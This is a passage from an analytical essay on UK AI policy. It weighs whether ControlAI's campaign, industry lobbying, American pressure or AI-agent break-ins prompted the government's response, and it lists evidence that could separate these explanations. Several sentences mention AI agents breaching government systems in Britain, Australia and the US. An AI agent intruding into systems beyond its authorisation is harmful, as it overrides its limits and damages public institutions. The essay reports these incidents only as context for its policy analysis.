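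Burnham's international policy is closer to what the campaign asked for. The September letter asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an agreement on superintelligence, and that month he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The 70 parliamentarians may have encouraged him if he read their letter before making the promise. But the G20 was also the obvious place for a British Prime Minister to raise AI in 2027, and his proposed principles stop well short of the ban that the signatories wanted.

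On this evidence, ControlAI deserves a good deal of credit for what members said and proposed. It may deserve a little credit for where the government's response appeared and how quickly ministers could prepare it. The break-ins are the most likely reason the government responded at all.

### Industry lobbying and American pressure

The campaign's opponents also had better access to ministers. Andrea Miotti, the campaign's founder, accused AI companies of lobbying the British and US governments to delay regulation, according to CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025), an article by a Christian charity. Miotti is not a neutral source, but official disclosures support the claim that the companies had better access. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, by lgonza's count, the technology department alone held 314 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, or about five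 a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants combined and none for ControlAI.

Lobbyists also tried to influence members of Parliament. Lord McNally, a signatory who sits on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told peers in June that the committee's briefings on AI seemed to come from two directions, one of which was the technology sector (Parallel Parliament).

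People also move between government and the companies. In September, Onwurah asked Narayan why Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. In her letter, published by UK Parliament, she asked how officials had assessed the conflict of interest and what would stop him passing on commercially valuable information. She did not accuse him of lobbying against a frontier AI bill, but the case shows how closely the government works with companies that such a bill would regulate.

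None of this proves influence, because the disclosures do not show what anyone asked for, and many of the meetings were probably about investment, data centres or public contracts. The companies also do not all want the same thing. The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what governments should be doing. They may well have urged him to act but preferred the international principles he chose over a British law with fines.

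American pressure is better documented, because ministers have described the problem. In October, Narayan reported talks about keeping AISI's early access to models, held at venues ranging from the King's gathering for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. A government that has to negotiate for access has a reason not to annoy those who grant it. In December, Jonathan Reynolds objected to a British law out of the same worry.

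There is no published record of the US threatening to withdraw that access if Parliament passed a frontier AI bill. Ministers may be responding to a private warning, to a reasonable guess about how Donald Trump would react, or to advice from companies that would benefit from the delay. Burnham seems to have tried to make his proposals acceptable in Washington. He called them "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", which suggests he thought the White House might accept principles even if it would resist a law.

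The government might also have avoided a bill without pressure, because it wanted growth and preferred to rely on existing regulators. Lobbyists are most effective when ministers already agree with them, which makes the effect of lobbying very hard to measure.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the missing evidence exists in government files or in ControlAI's own records.

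- **The first instructions for the AI agent clause.** If officials began work on it before July, the break-ins cannot have been the original cause, and Sobel's amendment becomes a more plausible one. A start in late July or August would point to the incidents.
- **AISI's earlier advice to ministers.** If AISI gave Starmer much the same warning in the spring and he did nothing, the change of Prime Minister matters more than it now appears. If the warning was new in November, so was the reason to act.
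- **Ministers' meetings from July to December 2026.** The existing count stops at the end of 2025. Later disclosures could show whether ministers met campaigners before the autumn announcements, and minutes would show what the companies asked for.
- **Drafts of Burnham's G20 promise.** A plan that predates 11 September would rule out the letter as its source.
- **The dates of ControlAI's briefings.** Members whom it met early could be compared with similar members it had not yet reached. If the first group raised superintelligence much more often, the briefings probably made the difference. The members who heard a briefing and declined to sign would be especially useful, because they would help to separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of signing.

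Comparing Britain with other countries is a rough way to test whether the campaign or the break-ins prompted the British response, and it requires no access to British files. AI agents also breached government systems in Australia and the US. If governments that ControlAI had never lobbied tightened their rules on AI agents at about the same time, the British response would look much more like a reaction to the break-ins. The US is a poor comparison because ControlAI is active there too, and members of Congress from both parties introduced their own AI Kill Switch Act in July.
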